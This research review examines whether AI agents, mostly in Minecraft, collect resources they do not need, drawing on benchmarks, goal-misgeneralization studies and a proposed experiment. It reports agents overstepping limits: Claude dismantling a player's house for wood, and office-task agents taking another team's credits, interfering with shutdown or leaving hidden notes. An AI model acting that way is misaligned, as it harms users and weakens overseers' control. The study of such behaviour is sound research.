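### GROOT's building tasks

*GROOT* includes a more varied set of tests called Minecraft SkillForge, with 30 tasks in six groups. Four of the five building tasks supply everything the agent needs. It gets a stack of dirt for a pillar, a stack of oak planks for an archway, buckets of water and lava for making obsidian, and snow blocks and carved pumpkins for a snow golem. The fifth task is to dig three blocks down and fill the top of the hole.

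Human judges compared pairs of videos using a scale for each task. For the archway, the scale runs from placing no planks, through one and then two pillars, to a finished arch. An agent that finished the arch would be at the top of the scale even if it then dug up blocks it didn't need. The agents had little opportunity to gather extra materials anyway, because the videos were 600 frames long, or half a minute at Minecraft's usual speed, and the agents started on plains, where trees are scarce.

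The grading scale for one of the tool tasks comes closer to describing gathering that the task doesn't need. The agent starts in a forest holding a flint and steel, and its task is to set fire to trees. Most of the other scales give the lowest grade for running away or ignoring the task, but this one gives it for attacking the tree. The researchers must have either seen agents do this or thought it likely. The agent might be following the familiar chopping habit, but it could also be pressing the wrong mouse button, since the left one attacks and the right one uses the item in hand. The researchers don't report how many videos received this grade.

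The failures the researchers explain have little to do with resources. GROOT built the snow golem in 60% of attempts and made obsidian in 50%. It often failed because it couldn't tell the items in its inventory apart and picked the wrong one. In some tasks it also tended to wander. The researchers reduced this by running a second copy of the model on a video of someone travelling freely and subtracting part of that copy's action scores from the original's. This significantly improved results for making obsidian and enchanting a sword.

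GROOT's training data contained a lot of gathering, yet the stray behaviour that its developers noticed and corrected was travelling. *Welcome to MineStudio!*, documentation from CraftJarvis, the group behind GROOT, lists OpenAI's recordings of free play and the early game, as well as the house-building and diamond-pickaxe recordings used for STEVE-1. GROOT learned from these recordings without starting from VPT. One team in the 2021 BASALT competition had a similar problem. Its agent did well partly because it learned to stay near a finished waterfall and end the episode instead of moving away. These are only the failures that researchers thought worth mentioning, but they would probably have noticed a strong tendency to gather.

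### What newer benchmarks could count

Recent benchmarks record more of what an agent does, but their scores still don't measure surplus gathering. The tasks from Yi and colleagues start with an empty inventory and reward the agent for obtaining items, so most of the gathering is needed. An item counts as obtained once the agent holds one, and further copies don't affect the score.

*MineExplorer* (2026) tests agents in scenarios where the designer chooses the surroundings and the starting inventory. Its inventory check sets only a minimum, so an agent that needs one log still passes if it collects forty. Another check counts the blocks of a given type inside a chosen area, so a designer could give the agent all the materials it needs, plant a tree nearby, and require all of the tree's logs to still be there at the end. The scenario template first clears the area and lays a flat grass floor,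 so the only trees there would be ones the designer added.

*MineCEraft* (2026) uses logs of an agent's actions to reconstruct every block it places or removes during a building task, then grades the finished structure by fixed rules. Researchers could use the removals to measure unneeded mining if they excluded blocks that the agent had placed itself and blocks that were in the way of the building. The agents are language models that write code to control the game, so any remaining removals would reflect their plans and tools more than habits copied from players' keystrokes.

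## Language-model agents asked to build, explore or stay put

Developers usually give a language-model agent standing instructions about how to play in addition to the user's goal, and some of these instructions ask for materials the goal doesn't need. The agent can therefore get a gathering habit from its prompt as well as from its training, which was the only possible source for STEVE-1. If such an agent has spare logs, it is worth reading its prompt before attributing them to the model.

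### The prompts in VoyagerVision

*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) extended Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, so that it could build things as well as collect them. In both systems, a language model proposes the next task, writes a program to carry it out, and then acts as a critic that decides whether the task succeeded. The system saves successful programs in a library for later use. *VoyagerVision* used OpenAI's GPT-4o and added screenshots, because the critic can't judge a building from a list of items.

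The critic's instructions, which come from the original Voyager, include the sentence "Exceeding the task requirements is also considered a success". In one of Voyager's examples, the task is to mine three logs, the player has four, and the correct verdict is success. The rule makes sense for collecting tasks, where an extra log does no harm. But an agent that built a small pole and also chopped forty logs would pass too, so the rule gives agents no reason to avoid a surplus, although it doesn't require one.

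The library could cause a single instance of over-collecting to recur. Suppose the model writes a pole-building program that chops ten logs when one would be enough. The critic passes it, the system saves it, and later programs reuse it. The agent would then over-collect on many tasks even though the language model hadn't changed, and emptying the library might stop this. Smyth and Suglia don't report a case like this.

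Another instruction could cause smaller surpluses. If the agent needs 11 logs and has 4, the prompt still requires the model to set the task as gathering 11, with the 4 counting toward that total. A program that doesn't subtract the 4 would mine 11 more and finish with 15, and the critic would accept that too.

The clearest case is dirt, which Smyth and Suglia wanted the agent to use as scaffolding. They told the model to make sure that the agent always had at least 16 blocks of it before a building task. They also told it to step back after building, stand on a two-block pile of dirt and look at the result, so that the critic would get a clear screenshot. A player can build a three-block pole from the ground, so most of the 16 blocks aren't needed for that task. An agent that collects them is following its instructions, which make sense for taller structures.

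The original Voyager prompt encouraged gathering much more strongly. Its overall aim was to discover and accomplish as many diverse things as possible, and it called for tasks that involved rare resources and better equipment. It ruled out building tasks and included the line "I don't want to stay in one place". Voyager was therefore very unlikely to choose waiting as a task, so its constant collecting is not evidence of what GPT-4 would do if asked to wait.

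### Five structures and their materials

Smyth and Suglia tested VoyagerVision on five structures, with ten attempts at each. Half the attempts were in flat worlds and half in ordinary ones. They typed in these tasks themselves, so the task-proposing prompt's rule about 16 blocks of dirt did not apply. The material figures in the table are calculated from the dimensions in the prompts, at four planks to a log.

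| Structure | Least material needed | Successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plank pole, 3 blocks high | 1 log | 7 |
| Wooden wall, 4 by 4 | 4 logs | 2 |
| Plank stairs, 3 blocks high | 2 logs | 6 |
| Three-tier plank pyramid | 14 logs | 2 |
| Nether portal | 10 obsidian, flint and steel | 1 |

It isn't clear whether the agent had to gather all this. Smyth and Suglia describe the tests as building "from scratch" and list no starting inventory, which suggests that it did. But they say a later experiment "also" required the agent to acquire its building materials, which suggests the first tests did not. The portal prompt includes the phrase "your flint and steel", which suggests the agent already had that item. Without knowing the starting inventories, we can't say that any particular log was unneeded.

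The researchers recorded only whether each structure was standing at the end. A count of leftover items would have been hard to interpret because the agent failed so often. An agent that collects four logs for a wall and then can't place the planks has a surplus only because it failed to build. The wall prompt also asks only for a "wooden" wall, so an agent building with whole logs would reasonably collect 16.

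In the later experiment, the model chose its own building tasks for 50 rounds. Over 12 runs, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures and succeeded at 39% of the building tasks it tried. Smyth and Suglia write that the model gathered resources mainly to build, such as getting wood for a structure. This is their only comment on the purpose of the gathering, and it is an impression rather than a count. Even a real surplus would be ambiguous, since another building task was always coming and spare wood would probably have been useful.

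### Explorers, villagers and a guard

The company Altera put groups of language-model agents into Minecraft, sometimes more than a thousand at once, to see whether they would form something like a society. Its report, *Project Sid* (2024), begins with a test of 25 individual agents, which started with empty inventories and too far apart to meet. After half an hour they had each collected an average of 17 kinds of item, and the best had 30 to 40.

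Altera had told every agent that it was an explorer whose goal was to explore and gather items, so those numbers aren't evidence of a separate urge to collect. Altera also counted kinds of item rather than quantities, so an agent with one log and an agent with two hundred would score the same. Some agents acquired fewer than five kinds, and much of the variation came from where the agents started.

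The instructions in Altera's village experiment put less emphasis on acquiring things. Thirty agents spent twenty minutes with the shared goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village, and each set itself smaller goals every few seconds. Altera then used a language model to sort the agents into roles and compared their actions. Artists tended to pick flowers, farmers gathered seeds, and guards crafted fences and iron pickaxes. An iron pickaxe isn't much use for guarding, but it could be useful to a growing village.

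Altera adjusted the action counts for how common each action was overall, to highlight what distinguished each role. If all thirty agents had chopped far more wood than the village could use, the adjusted counts would hardly show it. Finding a surplus would require the raw counts and an estimate of what the village needed.

The closest example of an agent that stays put comes from a separate experiment on taxes. Every two minutes, 25 agents had to deposit part of their inventories in community chests. Between deposits, most of them left to gather resources, but in several runs the guard stayed by the chests. Altera had given the agents different occupations and goals, so staying there fits the guard's role. If language-model agents gathered resources regardless of their role, the guard should have left too. However, Altera mentions this behavior only in passing, and it involves one agent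 per run. Altera also reports what share of their inventories the agents deposited, but not what the guard was holding.

Altera also tested an agent playing a chef, which was given a limited supply of food to hand out to four hungry characters. The agent handed out the food, giving more to characters it thought liked the chef. Altera studied who received the food, and doesn't say how much the agent kept or whether it looked for more.

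Altera lists as a limitation that its agents lack robust innate drives, such as survival, curiosity and community. This fits poorly with a persistent tendency to acquire things, but Altera gives it as a reason why the agents' societies don't develop further, and its examples of drives don't include acquisition.

### Finding a place in MineExplorer

*MineExplorer*, the 2026 benchmark that lets designers choose an agent's surroundings and inventory, includes tasks that only require the agent to find or reach something. An agent usually passes a finding task if it is within 16 blocks of the target and facing it to within 60 degrees. It passes a task about reaching a place if it enters a box drawn around that place. Neither check depends on the inventory, so an agent that stopped to chop a tree on the way would still get full marks if it arrived before its three minutes ran out.

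After every step, the software returns running totals of the blocks the agent has mined and the items it has crafted and picked up since the episode began. Anyone with the logs of the finding tasks could add up these totals to see whether agents gathered resources they didn't need, but the published results include only success rates, partial progress and the number of steps taken.

The successful runs were too short for much gathering. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, averaged 51 steps when it completed a single-stage task. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so this took about five seconds, and breaking one log by hand takes three seconds. Some of these tasks involve mining, so the average for finding tasks alone could differ, but a model that routinely collected wood first could not have been this quick.

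This doesn't cover failed runs, which last the full three minutes, or show what an agent would do after arriving. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 22% of the single-stage tasks. When people reviewed its failures, the most common problem was that it couldn't find its way. Failing to gather a needed resource was also common, and the paper doesn't mention the agent gathering unneeded ones. However, the reviewers were looking for why each task failed, and gathering a few extra logs would seldom cause a failure.

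### The diamond maximiser

*Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations*, Michael Andrzejewski's account of a hackathon project, describes a stranger failure by an agent that typed server commands instead of mining. A single command could fill a space with up to 32,768 blocks of any kind. The prompt called the agent an all-powerful god named "Diamond Maximizer" whose sole purpose was producing as many diamonds as possible inside a fixed area. After each set of commands, the program prompted it to continue and showed it the original instructions and its last ten actions.

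At first the agent placed only diamond blocks. At about its 14th action it began to place diamond ore, and at the 22nd it filled an area with gold ore. Over the next twenty actions it moved on to a "castle" of gold, glass and end stone. Andrzejewski saw the change begin at roughly the same point in several trials and calls it goal drift. He suspects that it starts with an unlikely word choice, such as "ore" instead of "block". That word may then stay in the recent history and make further departures more likely. The agent failed in all five attempts without a checker, but filled the whole area in all five when a second model periodically checked its actions and restated the goal.

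This isn't a case of unneeded gathering, though the gold might interest people worried about acquisitive AI. The goal was itself highly acquisitive, and the agent gave up nothing to get the blocks and kept none of them. If anything, it drifted from maximising towards decorating. The first step may not have broken the instructions, which encouraged creativity and asked for "diamonds", because diamond ore contains diamonds.

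Andrzejewski says the fix worked with both GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but he doesn't say which model built the castle. He has published the code and data, so others can examine the full runs. There was no control run with a plainer goal, such as filling the area with dirt. If the same agent also ended up placing gold in that run, that would suggest a preference for valuable materials. If it drifted to gravel and sand, the cause would more likely be the slow build-up of chance variations that Andrzejewski proposes.

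### Stories about Claude from 2024

The best-known stories of language models collecting too much in Minecraft come from autumn 2024, when people connected Anthropic's Claude models to the game through Mindcraft, an open-source project that lets a model play by issuing text commands. In the forum thread *AI trying to play Minecraft*, Micael reproduces an account by the X user @repligate, who played on a server with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus.

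When the players told Sonnet something like "we need some gold", it replied that it was now focusing on maximising gold acquisition. It then spent its time mining. The players rarely saw it, but they kept falling into the holes it left. "Some gold" sets no limit, and Sonnet seems to have taken it to mean as much as possible, so it could well have mined more than anyone wanted. But the players had asked for gold, so we can't tell from this what Sonnet does when nobody asks for anything.

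Sonnet also broke the windows of the players' house whenever it came to put things in a chest. Broken glass normally drops nothing in Minecraft, so Sonnet gained no materials. The account suggests that the windows may have been the shortest way in, and the route may have come from Mindcraft's movement code rather than the model.

The tools probably explain a similar incident. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #87* (October 2024), Claude Sonnet was building a treehouse on a Minecraft server and took apart someone's house for the wood. It had used a command to collect 15 jungle logs, and the command couldn't distinguish a tree from a wall. Sonnet continued until the owner noticed and told it to stop. It needed wood for the treehouse and asked for a definite amount, so the problem was where it got the wood. The newsletter's account is second-hand and includes neither the prompt nor a log.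 In another version that circulated online, a player asked for wood and the AI chopped down that player's own tree house. It's hard to tell whether this was the same event.

Tom's Guide's *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it built a mansion* describes a project by the X user Adonis Singh, who told the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to create a massive mansion step by step. The model built one with domes and arches. Singh didn't say in his post where the blocks came from.

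In @repligate's account, players also asked Sonnet for protection, a goal that needs little or no gathering. Sonnet teleported from player to player every few seconds and killed any monsters nearby. When someone told it to protect @repligate, it tried to wall the player in with blocks and kept adjusting the wall as the player ran away. It pursued this goal as single-mindedly as it had pursued gold, but @repligate mentions no mining for its own sake. The model apparently stopped collecting when its goal changed, as one would expect if it had been gathering only because it was asked to.

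This account is weak evidence. The poster was describing what was alarming about Sonnet, and may have left out routine gathering, such as picking up extra stone between rescues. The poster doesn't say whether Sonnet mined the blocks for the wall, had them left over or created them with a command. The account includes no item counts, full prompts or logs, and no run in which Sonnet had nothing to do. The models are also two years old.

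Claude 3 Opus, on the same server, often failed to act in the game because it kept role-playing in the chat. A model with a strong tendency to gather would presumably have collected resources anyway. But this doesn't show how a model would behave if told to stay put, and no published test from 2026 seems to measure what a language-model agent picks up when told to wait, stand guard or go sightseeing in Minecraft.

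## Surplus collecting in agents outside Minecraft

None of the Minecraft studies set out to vary how much of a resource an agent needed while keeping the rest of the task the same. Researchers have done this in simpler settings, first in small games and more recently in simulated office work. The game-playing agents kept collecting things that were no longer useful, while the language-model agents in the office tasks almost never did.

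### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by reaching it and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. It earns reward for each chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and the agent never had a reason to leave a key behind. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The rules and the reward stayed the same.

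In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. With six keys and three chests, for example, it would take three keys it could never use. The paper describes this behaviour as routine but doesn't count the surplus keys.

The detours slightly reduced the agent's reward. Training discounted rewards by 0.1% for each step of delay, so fifty steps spent fetching extra keys would lower the value of the last chest by about 5%. The game displays the agent's keys in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent lost more reward by spending the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures, leaving chests unopened.

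Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. This worked well in training because chests were so common that an agent holding a key soon came across one, and its score depended mostly on finding keys.

They saw the behaviour in several training runs that started from different random seeds. This is reassuring because chance can decide what an agent learns when its training is ambiguous. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* re-examines another of their experiments, in which an agent seemed to prefer objects of a familiar colour to objects of a familiar shape. The researchers trained more than 1,000 agents and found that repeating the same training with a different seed could change the preference.

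### How much surplus an agent has to see in training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the task on a small grid with a more lopsided ratio of keys to chests. Their ordinary training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could collect up to seven useless keys in a test maze. They also mixed mazes with plentiful keys into training, at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

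With standard training, the agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes had plentiful keys. In a different game, where the agent should fetch a coin but instead learns to run to the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues had largely fixed the problem by moving the coin in only 2% of training levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that rare counterexamples may not be enough to train away over-collecting. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and over-collecting hurts in a fraction α of the training mazes. An agent that scores nothing in those mazes but plays perfectly in the rest loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent is within a small margin of the best possible score, and α is smaller than that margin, the habit can survive. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on what the agent learns easily. A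 "gather first" routine could survive in Minecraft for the same reason.

Their remedy is to train more often on the mazes with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. When a program calculated the best score exactly by solving each maze, the most flexible version of the method worked at every rate they tried, as long as the training included some mazes with plentiful keys. When they estimated the best score from the agent's own past attempts, the same version did worse than standard training. If the agent seldom opens the few chests in a maze with plentiful keys, its attempts give too low an estimate of the best score, so its regret looks small.

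The same thing could hide unneeded gathering in Minecraft. An agent that always chops a tree before looking for a cave may appear to be doing as well as it can, unless the researchers know how quickly a competent player finishes the task.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose need for a resource disappears during the episode, whereas in the keys experiment the researchers changed the supply of a resource. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can carry up to ten shields and gets no points for picking them up.

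The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a world in which shields were useless. The researchers then tested every agent for 200 steps. They trained ten agents for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and ran each of the remaining eight for 100 episodes.

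By step 25, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters. Those with short training kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The paper charts the totals but doesn't give the figures. It describes the behaviour of the agents with short training as between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields, because they did eat some apples.

Agents trained on 100 or 200 steps behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random. The random agent is a useful baseline because any agent that walks around will step on a few shields by accident. The Minecraft tests have no such baseline, which makes it harder to tell dirt the agent picked up by accident from dirt it set out to collect.

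The shield result is better evidence than the keys result that agents collect surplus items even when doing so interferes with their goal, because collecting useless shields left them less time to collect apples. It also shows that training can easily prevent the habit, since agents that had experienced a world without monsters learned to stop.

In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, gathering is the goal but too much of it is harmful. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops in a world with room for ten, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. By the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree appearing is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. As the agent became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of its worlds and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It kept learning and eventually left enough trees standing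 to maintain the supply. The agent earned points for the wood, so the wood was never unneeded in the usual sense, but here too the over-collecting ended after the agent had experienced the resulting shortage.

### Is liking keys the same as being acquisitive?

The maze agent probably learned to like keys because keys predicted reward. A sceptic could argue that this has little to do with acquiring resources in general, but a standing tendency to acquire things can have any origin, including this one. Shah and colleagues define an agent's goal by what its behaviour achieves, without requiring it to have a desire or an internal representation of the goal. By that standard, "it likes keys" and "it has the goal of collecting keys" describe the same behaviour.

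The sceptic has a stronger case that the habit is narrow. The maze agent only ever had one goal, so nobody tested whether it would still stop for keys when asked to walk to a corner. Nobody offered it an unfamiliar but useful object either, such as a tool for breaking through walls. An agent with a general tendency to collect resources might pick up the tool once it had learned what the tool does, but an agent drawn only to keys would have no reason to.

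The agent also tried to reach the keys in its inventory display, which suggests a narrow habit of pursuing things that look like keys. It already had those keys, so touching their pictures would not have helped it open anything. An agent that valued being able to open chests should have ignored the pictures.

The difference between liking one resource and tending to collect resources in general is smaller in practice when one resource is useful for almost everything. A Minecraft agent that liked wood would look acquisitive under most instructions and waste time, whether or not it also cared about gold. But the two kinds of agent would need different training. Training with surplus keys should remove a liking for keys, as it did for Abdel Sadek and colleagues at a rate of about 10%. If the agent tended to collect resources in general, one would also have to check that it didn't start hoarding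 something else.

Unlike most of the Minecraft agents, the maze agent also gets no instructions that might override its collecting habit, though it can see that chests are scarce. When STEVE-1 was given unrelated instructions, it collected less wood than a VPT agent with no goal. The keys experiment therefore shows that an agent trained on a single goal can keep collecting after collecting stops being useful, but not whether it would do so if told to do something else.

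### A model that asks for what it already has

Telling an agent its task is not always enough to prevent surplus collecting. Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model, on simple sums with unknown values. The prompt described a computer that asks for the value of any unknown and gives the answer once it has them all. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns.

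The researchers then gave Gopher sums with between zero and three unknowns. It asked sensible questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it often asked questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Every example in the prompt included at least one question before the answer, and Gopher followed the examples instead of the description.

In an experiment that deliberately varied whether information was needed, Gopher had a written description of its task and still gathered information it didn't need. However, Gopher is an old model, and gathering information takes less effort than chopping a tree. A Minecraft prompt whose examples all begin with collecting wood could have a similar effect on a model that copies examples closely.

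### Useful and useless shortcuts in office tasks

The best recent evidence on agents that are told their goal comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026). It tests language-model agents on seven tasks on a simulated work computer with files, company policies and command-line tools. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In three tasks, the agent can use the shortcut to acquire a resource, by moving cloud credits out of another team's budget, running a job under a higher-priority account, or drawing on a restricted reserve so that an audit passes. In the other four, it can interfere with a shutdown or a maintenance stop, or leave hidden notes for its future sessions.

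The researchers ran ten models on every task under eight conditions, three times each, for 168 runs per model, 210 per condition and 1,680 in all. After each run, a program checked the state of the computer to see whether the agent had used the shortcut, so the scores don't depend on the model's explanation. The paper gives the counts for the baseline and the blocked procedure, and the other counts in the table are calculated from the differences it reports. The counts add up to 86, the published total.

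| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, agent watched | 6 | 2.9% |
| Policy vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Forbidden, critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, critical stakes and existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

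The two conditions that permit the shortcut are the most relevant here because they differ only in whether it is useful. A rule therefore can't explain why an agent leaves the shortcut alone when it is useless. Use of the shortcut fell from 8.1% when it was useful to 0.5% when it wasn't. If the agents had tended to acquire things regardless of need, the rate should have fallen much less.

These rates combine all seven tasks, and the researchers don't publish separate rates for resource acquisition under each condition. The *Instrumental Choices* website does give totals by task. Across all eight conditions, with 240 runs per task, agents took credits from another team in 37 runs, used the other account in 4 and drew on the reserve in 1. The useless condition produced only one case across all seven tasks, so the three resource tasks had at most one case in their 90 runs there (1.1%). In the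 other seven conditions, they had 41 or 42 cases in 630 runs (about 6.6%). This second comparison is less controlled, because those conditions also differ in what the policy allows and whether the official procedure works.

Agents used the shortcut most when they couldn't finish without it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other language models review the 86 cases, and the review supported the interpretation that the agent used the shortcut to complete its task in 83 of them. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first. The three doubtful cases all came from conditions that forbade the shortcut, so they don't affect the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts.

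The benchmark doesn't score the amounts transferred, but they are also informative. In one run with the official procedure blocked, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred exactly 500. In a run with a vague policy, Gemini 3 Flash had a projected shortfall of 80 credits and reported finishing with 580. It may have taken far more than it needed, but its summary doesn't show how much of the 580 came from the transfer. A benchmark that recorded the size of each transfer could detect over-collecting even when some collecting was necessary.

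Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in 168 runs each, so at most the other eight models contributed to the fall from 8.1% to 0.5%. The 0.5% is one case in 210 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6% even if every run is independent.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that agents take these shortcuts partly because they are useful, but that this behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Their result fits the strict prediction from instrumental reasoning, but it is less informative about the kind of incidental gathering that is easy in Minecraft. An agent has to find a tool and type a command to move credits, whereas a Minecraft player often starts beside a tree. The official procedure also worked in almost every run where it was available, so the agents had little reason to look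 for alternatives.

Unneeded gathering may be more common when it takes less effort. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) and a Korean counterpart tested three agents in scenarios modelled on real deployments. Agents that completed their tasks often mishandled data, for instance by accessing information they didn't need. They may have misjudged what the task required, or opened whatever they could access. One could distinguish these explanations by running the same scenarios with the unneeded files clearly labelled as irrelevant and checking whether the agents still opened them.

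## An experiment that would separate the explanations

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have focused on whether Minecraft agents gather resources they don't need. *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations* uses the game to test alignment, but its agent's task was to maximise diamond blocks, so the goal itself was about resources.

The nearest existing measure is in *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which collects 3,452 short Minecraft tasks and uses the model GPT-4o to grade videos of agents attempting them. One of the six grades, action control, reflects how well the agent avoided unrelated or unnecessary actions. One task is to sleep in a bed, which needs no gathering. In the easy version, the bed is right in front of the agent on an open plain, and the agent only has to right-click it. GROOT scored 0.85 out of 1 for progress on this task but only 0.40 for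 action control. In the hard version, set inside a house, it sometimes opened a chest or walked out instead. The action control grade doesn't distinguish gathering from wandering or fidgeting, so the 0.40 doesn't show whether GROOT collected anything. GPT-4o also sees only one frame in 30, and a player can dig up a block of dirt between two such frames.

The experiment described below is a proposal. Nobody has run it, although most of the parts already exist.

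### Four goals in the same worlds

The agent would get one of four goals: look at the sky, stand still, walk to a marker, or build a ten-block tower from blocks it already holds. Each episode would last five minutes, in daylight, with monsters and hunger switched off so that spare wood and food wouldn't make the agent safer. A tree would stand near the starting point without blocking the sky or the path to the marker.

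Looking at the sky and standing still take up the whole five minutes, so any chopping interferes with them. The marker could be a tall column of coloured wool 200 blocks away. At about 4.3 blocks a second, a player would reach it in 47 seconds, leaving more than four minutes when gathering no longer interferes with the goal. The tower task shows what the agent does when it has a use for blocks but already has enough. A stack of 64 cobblestone would be plenty, and players can't mine more by hand. The stack should go in the hotbar, the row of items always visible at the bottom of the screen, because Lifshitz and colleagues list that as a condition for STEVE-1 to build a tower.

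The comparisons could follow *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, which ran each robot policy from the same 200 starting states with the same random seeds and changed only the instruction. A Minecraft version would use the same worlds and starting positions for every goal.

Agents like STEVE-1 would need training to stand still, since they have hardly seen anyone do it. The robot researchers tried to teach this by replacing 15% of one policy's training instructions with empty, vague or random text and making "hold still" the correct response. Across three training runs, the retrained policies completed no task in 1,800 episodes with such instructions, but their arms often drifted. The policy from one run kept the arm in place in at least 87.5% of episodes for every such input, while the policy from another did so in 1% to 57%, depending on the input. The Minecraft test should therefore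 include several training runs and score "stood still" separately from "gathered nothing".

### What to count

The software should log and timestamp every item the agent gains, every block it breaks, every crafting action and the moment it meets its goal. The times matter because an agent that chops a tree before setting off for the marker may end up with the same inventory as one that chops a tree after arriving, but only the first has delayed meeting its goal.

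Researchers could measure that delay by running each world a second time with the trees removed. If an agent takes 47 seconds to reach the marker without trees and 65 seconds with them, the trees delayed it by about 18 seconds. The comparison would also detect an agent that stops at a tree, swings at it and leaves before the log breaks. The robot study similarly separated attempts from completed tasks.

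Researchers also need to decide in advance which episodes count as gathering. A reasonable rule would be at least one log, three other natural blocks, or any crafted item, excluding blocks that were in the agent's way. The threshold for other natural blocks is three because agents sometimes hit dirt by accident. That number is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers should publish the raw counts too.

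### Comparison runs

Every agent should also play with no goal, with a meaningless prompt, and with a goal that does need wood. The no-goal runs should use the same model with its goal blanked out, to avoid the mismatch in the STEVE-1 comparison.

Researchers should check what text the model receives when the instruction is blank, because one robot-control package in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task." The meaningless prompt could be "xxx", as in that study, where each robot policy performed the same task most often whether the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". If a Minecraft agent gathers as much under "look at the sky" as under "xxx", the instruction probably isn't affecting how much it gathers.

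The goal that needs wood tests whether the agent can chop a tree when asked. If the agent can't, then never chopping one when told to look at the sky doesn't show restraint.

People should play in the same worlds as the agents, with the same instructions. Some will get bored of looking at the sky and hit a tree, and the share who do is a fair benchmark for an agent trained to imitate people. They should have no way to finish early, and their pay should depend on meeting the goal. Otherwise, the experiment will mostly measure how seriously they took the task.

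Including an agent known to be acquisitive would also help, as a check that the counts can detect one. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained something close to this in Crafter. They gave the agent no task and rewarded it for its empowerment, which measures how many distinguishable outcomes it can bring about from its current position. An agent that can reliably produce any of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment. One part of the system practises skills and estimates the agent's empowerment, and another moves the agent towards places where the estimate is high. Early in training, the agents learned to make and use tools, and to build houses at night when enemies appeared.

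Ji and colleagues defined the outcomes in terms of the agent's inventory, so the agent earned reward for having control over what it carried. If the proposed counts didn't pick out such an agent, they would be flawed. The agent takes no instructions, however, so it could serve only as a no-goal comparison. A researcher could also add a little of this reward when training an agent that does follow instructions, then increase it until the test detects the difference.

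Language-model agents need a neutral prompt. The prompt Faldor and colleagues gave their Gemini players is a good start because it contains no game strategy, so it doesn't tell them to collect wood. But it does tell them to keep working while background jobs run and to build tools when manual play limits them. Experimenters would have to remove both instructions before asking an agent to stand still. The setup also included a fifth agent that never played and checked the players' claims against the record, which would be useful here too.

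### Changes that would expose each explanation

If the agent gathers under any of the four goals, the next step is to change one thing at a time. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their office tasks this way because an action alone doesn't show why a model took it.

| Explanation | Change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Copied habit | Strengthen the instruction, and compare with an agent trained by reward without human recordings | Gathering falls under stronger guidance, and the other agent does not share the habit |
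| Misreading | Reword the goal, and replace trees with lookalikes | Gathering varies with the wording, or the agent attacks the lookalikes |
| Preparing for later goals | Fill the starting inventory, and tell the agent this is its last goal | Gathering falls |
| Spare time | End the episode on success | Gathering disappears |
| "Gather first" routine | Train with many goals that need no resources | The first few logs disappear |
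| Gathering for its own sake | Put trees out of sight and make gathering costly | The agent looks for wood and accepts the cost |

Ending the episode on success works for the marker and the tower, but the other two goals last until time runs out. Ending the episode early also wouldn't prevent a "gather first" routine, because the agent would gather before meeting the goal.

A player with all 36 inventory slots occupied can't pick up a new kind of item, so an agent that starts with a full inventory could chop down trees and gain nothing. It's better to supply plenty of wood and food but leave some slots free, and to measure gathering by counting the blocks the agent breaks.

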